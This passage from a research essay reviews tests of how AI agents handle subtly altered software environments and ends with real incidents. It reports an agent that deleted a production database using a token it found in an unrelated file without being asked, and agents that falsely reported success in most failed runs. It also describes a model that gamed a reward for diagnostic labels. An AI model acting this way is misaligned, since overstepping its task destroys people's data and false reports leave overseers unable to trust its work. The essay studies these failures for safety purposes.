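In long programs, even a weak tendency to fall back on a symbol's usual meaning may become a serious problem. If a model uses the new meaning correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get through 20 uses without an error in about 82% of cases, but through 100 uses in only about 37%. An agent that works for hours on an unusual machine may face a similar problem, because it has to remember the difference each time it types a command that behaves differently there.

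A second task supports the idea that models make mistakes on individual steps. The researchers asked models which rules apply in programs whose variables don't change until the last step, so there were few values to track. With the K rules, o3-mini scored 93% under the standard meanings, 84% with unknown letters and 65% under the swapped meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% under the standard meanings and 98% under the swapped ones.

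Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps before it answers, roughly tripled Llama's score under the standard rules and quadrupled it with unknown letters, but lowered its score under the swapped rules from 5% to 2%. None of the four models without reasoning training, including Llama, scored above 8% on swapped programs with this prompt. Writing out the steps probably helps a model keep track of a calculation, but the model will still get the wrong answer if it reads `+` as "add" at every step.

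Training a model to reason didn't reliably solve the problem either. Under the swapped rules, reasoning models scored from 2%, for a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason, to 98%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models differ in size, training data and much else, so this comparison can't show why Gemini did so much better.

### Puzzles with one detail changed

Tests that redefine an operator include a notice of the change, which look-alike environments usually lack, so altered puzzles resemble those environments more closely in this respect.

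*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents 97 well-known puzzles, each changed slightly so that the answer becomes obvious. One puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They cannot, and proving it takes some mathematics. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

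All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the easy versions. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

To separate the effect of familiar text from generally poor reasoning, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting but kept the logic the same. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All nine models tested this way did better in the new setting. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and o3's rose from 75% to 80%.

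The logic was the same, so the familiar wording probably caused this difference. But it explains only some of the failures, because GPT-4o still got nearly half of the rewritten puzzles wrong. The rewritten puzzles may still have resembled the originals enough to trigger the old solutions, or the model may have had other difficulties with them.

Human reviewers also read the models' explanations and found material from the original puzzle in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 solutions and in 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In 20 of those 34, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong answer with almost exactly the original solution. o1 correctly answered yes to the easy chameleon puzzle, but it did so by adapting the proof from the hard version and never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up.

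In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) turned 25 classic puzzles into 149 altered versions with different answers. In one of the classic riddles, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. An altered version takes place on a hot day in heavy rain, and the solver must decide whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

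Of the eleven models tested, the strongest came close to perfect scores on the original puzzles, but on the altered ones o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Reasoning helped on the altered puzzles, where o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o didn't, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 didn't.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried prompts that told five smaller open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the new prompts also included instructions about the format of the answer, so some of the gain may have come from better formatting. Luchins's warning, "Don't be blind," seems to have helped people more with the water jug problems.

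*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models of any of these puzzle tests, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of its 30 riddles is about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so counting the days explains it.

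Nine models answered each question ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. About 91% of their wrong answers to the altered riddles were based on a trick that was no longer there. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

The comparison with people is imperfect because the researchers left out answers from participants who already knew a riddle, while many of the riddles were probably in the models' training data. People who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also have blurted out that the horse was named Friday.

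To test memory, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved the altered version. This is the most direct support in these studies for the argument that stronger expectations make look-alikes more dangerous.

However, this supports only a narrow version of the argument. Remembering a particular riddle made its altered version harder, but more capable models still tended to do better on altered puzzles overall. On the trivial puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 19.6% and its o3 scored 74.2%, even though o3 also did better on the originals and so presumably knew them at least as well. This fits the results from the chess players.

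Newer models didn't always do better. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy on altered riddles, while Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models that lost the most. So was Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had handled swapped operators almost perfectly in short programs. A model that overrides one strong expectation may still follow another, so doing well on one of these tests is weak evidence of doing well on the others. According to the researchers, all nine models answered the riddles without an extended reasoning mode and had to explain their answers in a single sentence. Reasoning helped in the other puzzle studies, so the same models might do better with that mode on.

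Most of the models in these experiments are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and those in the swapped-operator test and the first two puzzle studies date from 2025 or earlier. The scores are therefore poor estimates of how often today's best models would fail, but the comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar versions still show how the failure works.

One objection is that it is reasonable to expect a trick in a riddle. Almost every question that sounds like a riddle has one, and hardly anyone would ask some of the altered questions, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?", without a joke in mind. A model that responds with a joke may be closer to what people usually want than one that answers "a fly". The researchers allowed for this in part by accepting unexpected answers that made logical sense.

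Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether this question needed a trick. The reply is convincing for the cowboy question. A model may start with a strong expectation that the horse is named Friday, but the word "Monday" in the prompt rules this out, much as `SunOS` rules out Linux. The model therefore fails to use evidence it already has, whereas an agent in a look-alike environment also has to find the evidence.

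### Why a single stated fact usually wins

These results seem to conflict with the finding that models usually go along with a prompt when it states a single fact that contradicts what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this with 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and put a sentence with a wrong answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time.

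The models followed the false sentence partly because they often had no correct answer in memory. Without the added sentence, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 only 62%. But on the third of questions about the best-known subjects, both models still followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time, almost the same rate as overall. In another version, the prompt included each model's own earlier answer before contradicting it. Even when that answer had been right, Claude switched in 93% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 98%.

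The models followed the false sentence less often when the conversation already contained their own answer and the user then presented the sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. For the best-known subjects, the rate fell to about 71% for both. Stronger memory did make the models resist more, as the argument about priors predicts, but only after they had given an answer.

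Telling the models which source to trust had a much larger effect. In a smaller test with 100 questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When the prompt told them to rely on their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude followed the false sentence in 7.6% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 6.1%. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and most of its questions concern films, books and other creative works. Even so, the change is large enough to suggest that the models can probably choose between memory and the prompt.

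Earlier studies of such conflicts disagreed. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that they accepted the new one about 96% of the time. He suspects that the documents caused the difference. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in an existing passage, so the other details still pointed to the original answer, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new one. The passages with a replaced name resemble a look-alike environment in that nearly everything in them matches the typical case. The models also came from different generations, which could explain some of the gap.

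A stated fact probably differs from a swapped operator mainly in how much the model has to do with the new information. If a sentence names the director of a film, the model only has to repeat the name. To run a program in which `+` means minus, it has to apply the new meaning repeatedly, and one mistake can make the result wrong. A model could therefore repeat a new fact correctly almost every time and still fail at a long task that depends on using it.

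Puzzles also differ from stated facts because nothing marks a changed number as important, whereas a false sentence about a film answers the question directly. The familiar wording may lead the model to recall a complete solution before it has considered the change, much as if it had already committed to an answer. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly, but it is consistent with the higher scores on the same problems in a new setting.

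If this account is right, today's leading models would probably pass the simple version of Redefine and say that the first digit of π is 4. They would probably also heed a prompt line such as "on this machine, `killall` stops every process", at least the first time they needed the command. The longer the job, the more chances they would have to revert to the old meaning.

In a text test, however, the researcher puts that line in the prompt. An agent on an unfamiliar server may have to run `uname` or open a manual to get the same information, and none of these tests measures whether it would do so. They also don't let the model try something harmless first or ask the user a question. Every wrong answer counts the same, whether it concerns a chameleon or a cowboy, while an agent's mistake might be trivial to undo or might delete a company's records. A model that scores well on altered text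 may therefore still be careless on a real machine, and one that scores poorly may still behave safely if it makes its mistakes where an error message lets it correct them.

Readily accepting stated facts can also make things worse. A model that accepts nearly every sentence it reads will probably accept a "staging" label on a database that has since gone live. Its general knowledge that labels go out of date will help only if something prompts it to doubt this one.

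## Tests of agents in altered software environments

A fair test of an agent in a look-alike environment is rather hard to build, because most changes to a machine don't affect a given task. Removing a tool the agent never uses makes no difference, while removing one it can't do without makes the task impossible. A useful change breaks something the agent assumes will work but leaves it another way to finish.

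Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, describe AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a system that finds such changes automatically. It works on tasks for agents that type commands into a Linux terminal. Each task has an instruction, a machine to work on and a program that grades the result.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first attempts the ordinary task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists any assumptions in them that the instruction doesn't guarantee. For example, an attempt might assume that a certain folder is writable or that a command is the standard version. Next, GPT-5.5 proposes small changes to the machine, each of which would break one assumption. For each promising proposal, it builds the altered machine and writes a new reference solution. The instruction and grading standard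 stay the same, so the agent gets no warning of the change.

An altered task then has to pass several checks. The new reference solution must succeed on the altered machine, and the original one must fail there. GPT-5.5 must also succeed at least once in eight more attempts at the altered task. AGNI discards the task if any attempt succeeded without adapting to the change or involved trying to cheat the grader.

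In one of the resulting tasks, the agent must count the lines in a set of log files that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The obvious method is to search with `grep`, the standard text-search command, which works if the files use UTF-8, where each ordinary English letter is stored as one byte. AGNI saved the logs in UTF-16, which uses two bytes per letter, so a zero byte follows each letter. The file names and text are unchanged, but `grep` reports zero matches, without an error message, because the letters of "ERROR" are no longer stored side by side.

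In one run, the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, recognised UTF-16, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another run, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the `grep` search and concluded that the words weren't there. Such a silent failure could matter at work, since someone reading a log summary that lists no errors may assume that none occurred. Singh and colleagues chose these two runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show that the smaller model is better at handling this problem.

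### How seven models did

The tests used 345 pairs of ordinary and altered tasks from three collections: Endless Terminals, TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). Each of seven models attempted both versions of every task five times. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed, first on the ordinary version and then on the altered one.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
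| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
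| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered version of every set. But AGNI included a task only if the original solution failed on the altered machine, so part of this gap comes from how the tasks were selected. Most real changes to a computer break nothing, and a test that included them would show a much smaller drop. The results measure how often agents fail when a change breaks the original solution, but not how often they encounter such changes in real work.

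Most successes on the altered tasks were genuine. Agents used the changed part of the machine in over 90% of runs, and at most 2.7% of any model's successes avoided it. On the first set, the average agent passed more than half of the AGNI tasks designed to make the standard solution fail.

GPT-5.5's own scores are harder to interpret. AGNI aimed its changes at assumptions that GPT-5.5 had made, which tends to lower its scores, but it also discarded every altered task that GPT-5.5 couldn't solve, which tends to raise them. GPT-5.5 also rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could arise in practice, but this is weak evidence that they are realistic because GPT-5.5 had generated them itself.

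The pass rates also count failed tasks without measuring the damage they cause. An agent that writes a wrong number to a file gets the same score as one that deletes the file. The tests run on a disposable machine.

Some behaviour that passes these tests might be unwelcome in a real company. In one altered task, an agent that tries to start a server with `nohup`, a command for keeping programs running in the background, gets the message "Operation not permitted", and it passes if it starts the server another way. Singh and colleagues also count it as a valid adaptation if an agent finds a folder read-only and makes it writable again, though on a real server an administrator may have locked that folder on purpose. They acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by breaking operational rules, but their scoring doesn't penalise this.

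### Between seeing a sign and finding the cause

The researchers added a description of the change to the instruction, without advice on how to handle it, to measure how much of the performance loss came from missing information. On the Endless Terminals tasks, this recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. This fits the earlier finding that models usually use facts in the prompt well. The remaining losses came from agents that were told what had changed and still couldn't finish the task.

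The agents often noticed that something was wrong. An automated judge, again based on GPT-5.5, labelled how far each run got. It counted a change as recognised if the agent treated something as unexpected, as diagnosed if it identified what had changed well enough to respond, and as revised if a new approach got past the obstacle.

| Stage reached on altered tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
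| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models detected problems equally often, but Grok frequently failed to identify the cause. The judge had access to each run's pass or fail result, which may have influenced its labels. Grok ran without a reasoning mode, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without one and was among the best at adapting.

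Weaker agents often repeated approaches that had already failed. Grok did this at least once in 40.7% of its runs on altered tasks, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Others stopped too early. In 31% of its runs, Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished right after a failed or partly successful step.

An agent can also settle on an innocent explanation for an error. In one task, GPT-OSS-120B had to repair `pip`, the program that installs Python packages. The altered machine also had a line in a settings file that stopped `pip` from looking up packages. In one run, the agent restored the program, tried to install a package and got the message "No matching distribution found". It blamed the Python version without checking and declared the repair complete. In another run, the same model read the settings, removed the line and passed.

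Agents that found a way around a change completed the task more often when they had diagnosed the change first. In these runs, Grok completed the task 64% of the time when it had diagnosed the change and 20% when it hadn't. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. Changes that are hard to diagnose may also make the rest of the task harder, so diagnosis probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

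More reasoning often improved performance on the altered tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its pass rate on these tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and the gap between its pass rates on ordinary and altered tasks shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, from 22.2% to 35.3%, but it got better at ordinary tasks too, so its gap only fell from 52.8 to 48.9 points. Kimi-2.6 did best with medium effort, at 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% with high effort.

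### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues also tested how training on ordinary machines affects an agent's ability to adapt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks. Its pass rate on other ordinary tasks from the same collection rose from 36.3% to 56.9%, but its pass rate on altered ones rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%. The model didn't lose any ability to adapt, but most of the improvement was on ordinary tasks.

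Replacing half of the training tasks with altered ones raised the pass rate on new altered tasks to 27.6%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. Training on both the ordinary and altered versions of the same tasks raised it slightly further, to 29.5%. The larger Qwen3-14B also improved, from 24.6% to 35.5%.

AGNI made the changes for both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned what sort of change it makes. The benefit was small on TB-Lite, a separate collection, where Qwen3-8B's score on altered tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0%.

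With a training method called ECHO, the model also learns to predict what the terminal will print. After training with ECHO on ordinary tasks alone, Qwen3-8B passed 26.3% of attempts at altered tasks, almost as many as after practice with altered ones. Pretraining also teaches a model to predict text, so this result suggests that better knowledge of how machines normally respond can help an agent even when they respond differently. The gap between ordinary and altered tasks was still 42.4 percentage points, because the pass rate on ordinary tasks had risen to 68.7%.

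The researchers also had the model label each command's purpose as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. When they trained it with these labels on the paired tasks, it passed 37.9% of altered attempts, up from 29.5%.

Rewarding the model for the right sort of label worked less well, and the model apparently learned to look as if it was investigating. One scheme gave a small bonus when the model tried a new fix after a failure and a step labelled "diagnose" or "revise". The model then used one of these labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its pass rate on altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

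### Tools that change after the agent has used them

AGNI's agents began each task without experience from earlier ones, so their expectations came mostly from training. Xu and colleagues also tested agents that had learned the wrong thing from their own recent work.

The baseline was the earlier test in which agents were new to a service whose documentation didn't explain what its numbers meant. These agents mostly followed their defaults and succeeded in 63% of runs across four kinds of number. The researchers used each kind's two conventions equally often, so an agent that always followed one default without checking would score about 50%. Four of the six models scored between 43% and 52%.

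In other runs, the agent first completed a similar task whose request explained the convention, for example that month 0 was January. When the service worked the same way in the next task, the success rate was 100%, so one explanation and one successful task were enough to override a default from pretraining.

The 100% figure is slightly too high because the researchers excluded 27 episodes in which a model called Inkling failed the first task ten times in a row, although the request stated that day 0 was Monday.

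When the service switched to the other convention between the two tasks without notice, success fell to 23%, compared with 63% for agents with no experience. In every run with a switch, the agent's first entry followed the old convention.

With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of runs, depending on the kind of change. Agents with out-of-date experience still succeeded in only 26–49%, and they searched the documentation before their first entry in at most 6% of runs.

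Sometimes the agents didn't need to search for the change. In one case, a calendar renamed the field for participants from `attendees` to `guests`. The agent received the new name in the tool definition with its next request, but still wrote `attendees` in 65% of runs. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with nobody invited. In a run with a different field, GLM-5.3-Flash detected that the definition no longer included it, but its reasoning was: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

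The agents falsely reported success almost as often with incomplete documentation as with complete documentation. They reported success in 405 of 438 failed runs, or 92%. In 12 runs, they told the user that the change hadn't taken effect.

Agents with complete documentation did worse as they gained experience, succeeding in 46% of runs after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. This is probably the clearest sign in these tests that a stronger expectation makes a look-alike environment more dangerous. The result resembles Osgood's finding that interference grew as people learned more lists with the same cues. But the expectation came from a few recent tasks, so this doesn't show that more pretraining has the same effect.

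A silent change lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent had only its own notes or a script from an earlier session. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, though still in only about a quarter to a third of runs.

### What helped experienced agents

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on agents with out-of-date experience. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, with a dash for combinations they didn't test.

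| Remedy | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 23 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50 | – |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29 | – |
| The same instruction, in the request | 99 | 25 |
| Service returns the stored entry | 79 | – |
| Instruction to check the result and correct it | 91 | 69 |

A general warning that the service had changed had almost no effect. An instruction to read the documentation backfired when it appeared in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions. There, 98% of agents followed it on the first task but only 4% did on the second, apparently because they treated the documentation as already read. When the instruction was part of the new request, every agent searched the documentation. But success stayed at 25% when the documentation was incomplete, because reading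 it helps only if it contains the answer.

Checking the result was more robust because it didn't depend on the documentation. But agents needed 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about three for an agent whose experience was still valid.

The service could also show the stored entry after each change without the agent asking. This raised success to 79%, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong entry and left it unchanged. Some safeguards in deployed systems have the same weakness, since they show the agent a warning and rely on the agent to act.

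Agents also copied good habits from their history. In one test, the researchers wrote the record of the earlier task themselves and included a step in which the agent read back the entry. Agents then succeeded 88% of the time after a silent change, because most of them copied the check along with the outdated call. Repeating earlier steps is therefore less dangerous when those steps include a check.

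The tests used short tasks on small artificial services and changed one thing at a time. The researchers did not preregister the tests with incomplete documentation, meaning they had not fixed the design and predictions in advance. With incomplete documentation and out-of-date experience, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 93% of runs, GLM-5.3-Flash in 40%, and the other four models in 2% or less. Success rates closely tracked how often each model read back its entries.

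### Tools with meaningless names

The tests above all depend on something familiar, which *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removed. It gave agents 28 tools for jobs such as listing folders or checking a network, but the tools had names like `fn_d588`, and their inputs and outputs had equally meaningless labels. The agents had no documentation, so they had to call a tool to find out what it did. Like the unknown letters in PLSemanticsBench, these names gave a model no hint of what to expect.

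Each episode consisted of five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task. On average, the fifteen models completed all five tasks in 93% of episodes with ordinary names and 32% with scrambled names.

Results varied widely around this average. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed every episode, while six models completed none. The successful models worked by experimenting, which took more actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 81 per episode instead of 25. Each model had only 20 episodes in each condition, so small differences between models mean little.

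Plainly strange tools can therefore cause more failures than look-alike ones, at least among weaker models, but these failures are easier to spot. Every failure by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro happened because the model ended the episode early. A user is less likely to believe the job is done when an agent gives up than when it reports that it has scheduled a meeting but the meeting has no participants.

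In a harder version, a quarter of the tools swapped names before each new task, so a name the agent had learned could now belong to a different tool. The three strongest models still completed 90–100% of episodes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 152 actions. The completion rate of the much smaller Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 55% to 25%. In one episode, it kept using a name that had previously belonged to a file-search tool. Because the calls now returned empty lists instead of an error, it attributed the problem to its search pattern and kept trying new ones.

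Reasoning effort mattered a great deal here. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of these episodes with low effort and 90% with high effort.

The agents could have recovered with far fewer extra actions. The tools had exchanged names in a cycle, so each wrong result was a clue to which name to try next. If the name that used to read files now lists users, the agent can try the name that used to list users, and continue this way until it finds the tool that reads files. Toh and colleagues calculated that this method would take about four extra actions per task on average. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 24 and Claude Sonnet 5 about 32. Gemini tried the right name soon after a clue 11.0% of the time, hardly more than the 10.8% expected by chance.

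Toh and colleagues interpret this as a failure to reason from what the agents already knew. That seems fair, but real software updates rarely rearrange tools in a cycle, so an agent has little reason to look for this pattern. The more important result for look-alike environments is that the strongest agents noticed the change and recovered at all.

### Loud changes, silent changes and stronger models

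None of these studies tested the same change with and without an error message, but Xu and colleagues made some silent changes easier to see. Experienced agents succeeded in 26% of runs when only the documentation mentioned a new field or value, and in 49% when the tool definition listed it as well. Returning the stored entry had a similar benefit. Xu and colleagues also cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who found that agents' recovery was 37% lower after implicit failures than after explicit errors.

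A clear error message isn't always enough for an agent to adapt, though. In AGNI's `nohup` task, GPT-5.4-mini got the same "Operation not permitted" message in two runs. In one, it read the log and started the server without `nohup`. In the other, it kept trying commands that used `nohup` and never got the server running.

Missing tools can cause the same behaviour. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) built successive versions of an online shop for agents to work in, some without tools that earlier versions had. Four of the five models completed a smaller share of their task steps after the removals. GPT-5's share fell from 56% to 45%, while its average number of tool calls per task rose from 8.1 to 20.6, apparently because it kept calling tools that no longer worked. Each version had its own tasks, so the removals may not explain the whole difference. Records of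 earlier versions usually reduced the number of calls without raising success, which is consistent with the effect of out-of-date experience.

Whether a failure is loud or silent can also depend on what the agent does. In another AGNI task, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service on a machine with a setting that pointed the service to a missing database script. The software built without error in both runs that Singh and colleagues describe. In one run, the agent then started the service, saw the error and fixed the problem. In the other, it confirmed that the finished file existed and stopped, and the service failed when the grader tried to start it.

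Stronger models generally lost less performance in altered environments, especially relative to their scores on ordinary tasks. In the AGNI tests, the four models with the best ordinary scores lost 10% to 39% of their pass rate, depending on the model and the set, while the other three lost 51% to 68%. The three models that mastered scrambled names also did best when the names changed.

The pattern is much less reliable among models of similar ability. On the ordinary Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but on the altered ones it scored about 12 points lower. GPT-5.5 led the ordinary tasks with 97.0% but did no better than Kimi-2.6 on the altered ones. A company choosing between two good agents by their standard task scores could easily pick the one that adapts worse.

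These results count against the simple claim that more capable models handle look-alike environments worse. They can't settle what effect pretraining has, because none of the studies varied it on its own. The models also differ in size, later training and reasoning effort.

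## Accidents with the wrong database or the wrong operating system

The agents in these tests worked on disposable machines, so their mistakes did no real harm. In several reported accidents, agents deleted data that people were using. These reports are harder to interpret than the experiments, because most come from the person who lost the data and nobody can rerun the events with one detail changed. But they include complications that the tests leave out, such as keys that gave more access than their owners realised.

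### Live systems reached from routine tasks

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

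The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means a wrong key or password. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Railway's system carried out the agent's deletion request without asking for confirmation, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

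The request identified the volume only by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`, which doesn't indicate whether the volume belongs to staging or production. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This would have been a good guess at many firms, which give staging its own storage and keys, but PocketOS's token worked on everything in the Railway account.

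Asking Crane would have settled the matter, since he had never told the agent to delete anything. The agent could probably also have sent Railway a harmless request for the volume's details, including which services used it.

It is unclear whether staging and production shared this volume or whether the agent had picked up the ID of a separate production volume. The agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether the volume was shared. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab simply calls it a production volume. If the environments shared it, an agent that checked only whether staging used the volume would have confirmed that it did and deleted it anyway. The agent needed to check what else depended on the volume.

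Crane and Railway also disagreed about the token and the backups:

| | Crane, 25 April | Abdelwahab, 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower tokens | Railway doesn't offer them | Railway offers tokens for one workspace, project or environment, but customers can easily miss them |
| Backups | In the same volume, so they went with it | Railway keeps extra copies off-site; the deletion made the backups look unavailable |
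| State of the data | Restored from a three-month-old copy, with gaps | Fully recovered |

The two accounts differ less about tokens than they seem to. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains, and Crane complained that such a token could also delete a disk. Most of the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token restricted to staging would have blocked a request to delete a production volume. But if PocketOS needed to manage its live service's domains, a token restricted to production would presumably have let the agent delete the production volume too.

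Railway's system contained a look-alike of its own. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. The same deletion through the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. Somebody who knew only the website would have had good reason to think that deleting a volume was reversible. (Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.)

When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Drivers had arrived that Saturday morning to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them, and Crane had spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware reproduces an announcement dated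 Monday, 27 April, perhaps because of time zones. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes, which Cooper counted from when his team connected with Crane. PocketOS and its customers had a very bad weekend, but they seem not to have permanently lost the three months of bookings.

Crane's first post isn't entirely consistent either. In it, he quotes a reply Cooper gave after Crane raised the alarm publicly, but later complains that Cooper hasn't responded in public. This is an understandable slip from someone in the middle of a crisis, but many people will have read only that post. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's official incident monitor, has an AI-written summary that lists "significant data loss" among the effects. Anyone using such entries to count permanent losses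 would probably include this one.

The recovery also depended on how the agent had deleted the data. Another Railway customer later accidentally ran `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, which deletes a whole group of tables, on a production database. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer asked for the same recovery. A reply explained that the cases were very different because Railway has safeguards for when a whole volume is deleted. If the PocketOS agent had instead logged in to the database and emptied the tables, Crane might have been left with his three-month-old copy.

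The agent mistook production for staging, but that was only part of the problem. Nobody had asked it to delete any volume, even one used only for staging, or to use a token it happened to find. If it had stayed within its task, it would have done no harm, whatever it believed about the volume.

Crane stressed that he had paid for the most capable model available, to answer the objection that he should have used a better one. The incident shows that a strong model can make this mistake, but not that a weaker one would be safer in general. In this case, a weaker agent might well have got stuck at the credential mismatch, because finding the token and writing a valid request to Railway took some skill, as did adding `CASCADE` in the earlier example of emptying a table.

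In another accident, reported by Fortune (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation had no accurate record of which parts of the system were real. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates but instead deleted the live network, services and a database holding years of course data.

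Here the false information came from Grigorev's own machine, so rereading it would not have helped the agent, though comparing the list of things to delete with what was actually running might have helped. Grigorev recovered the data with help from support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He later wrote that he had relied on the agent too much by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

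### Files lost on Windows

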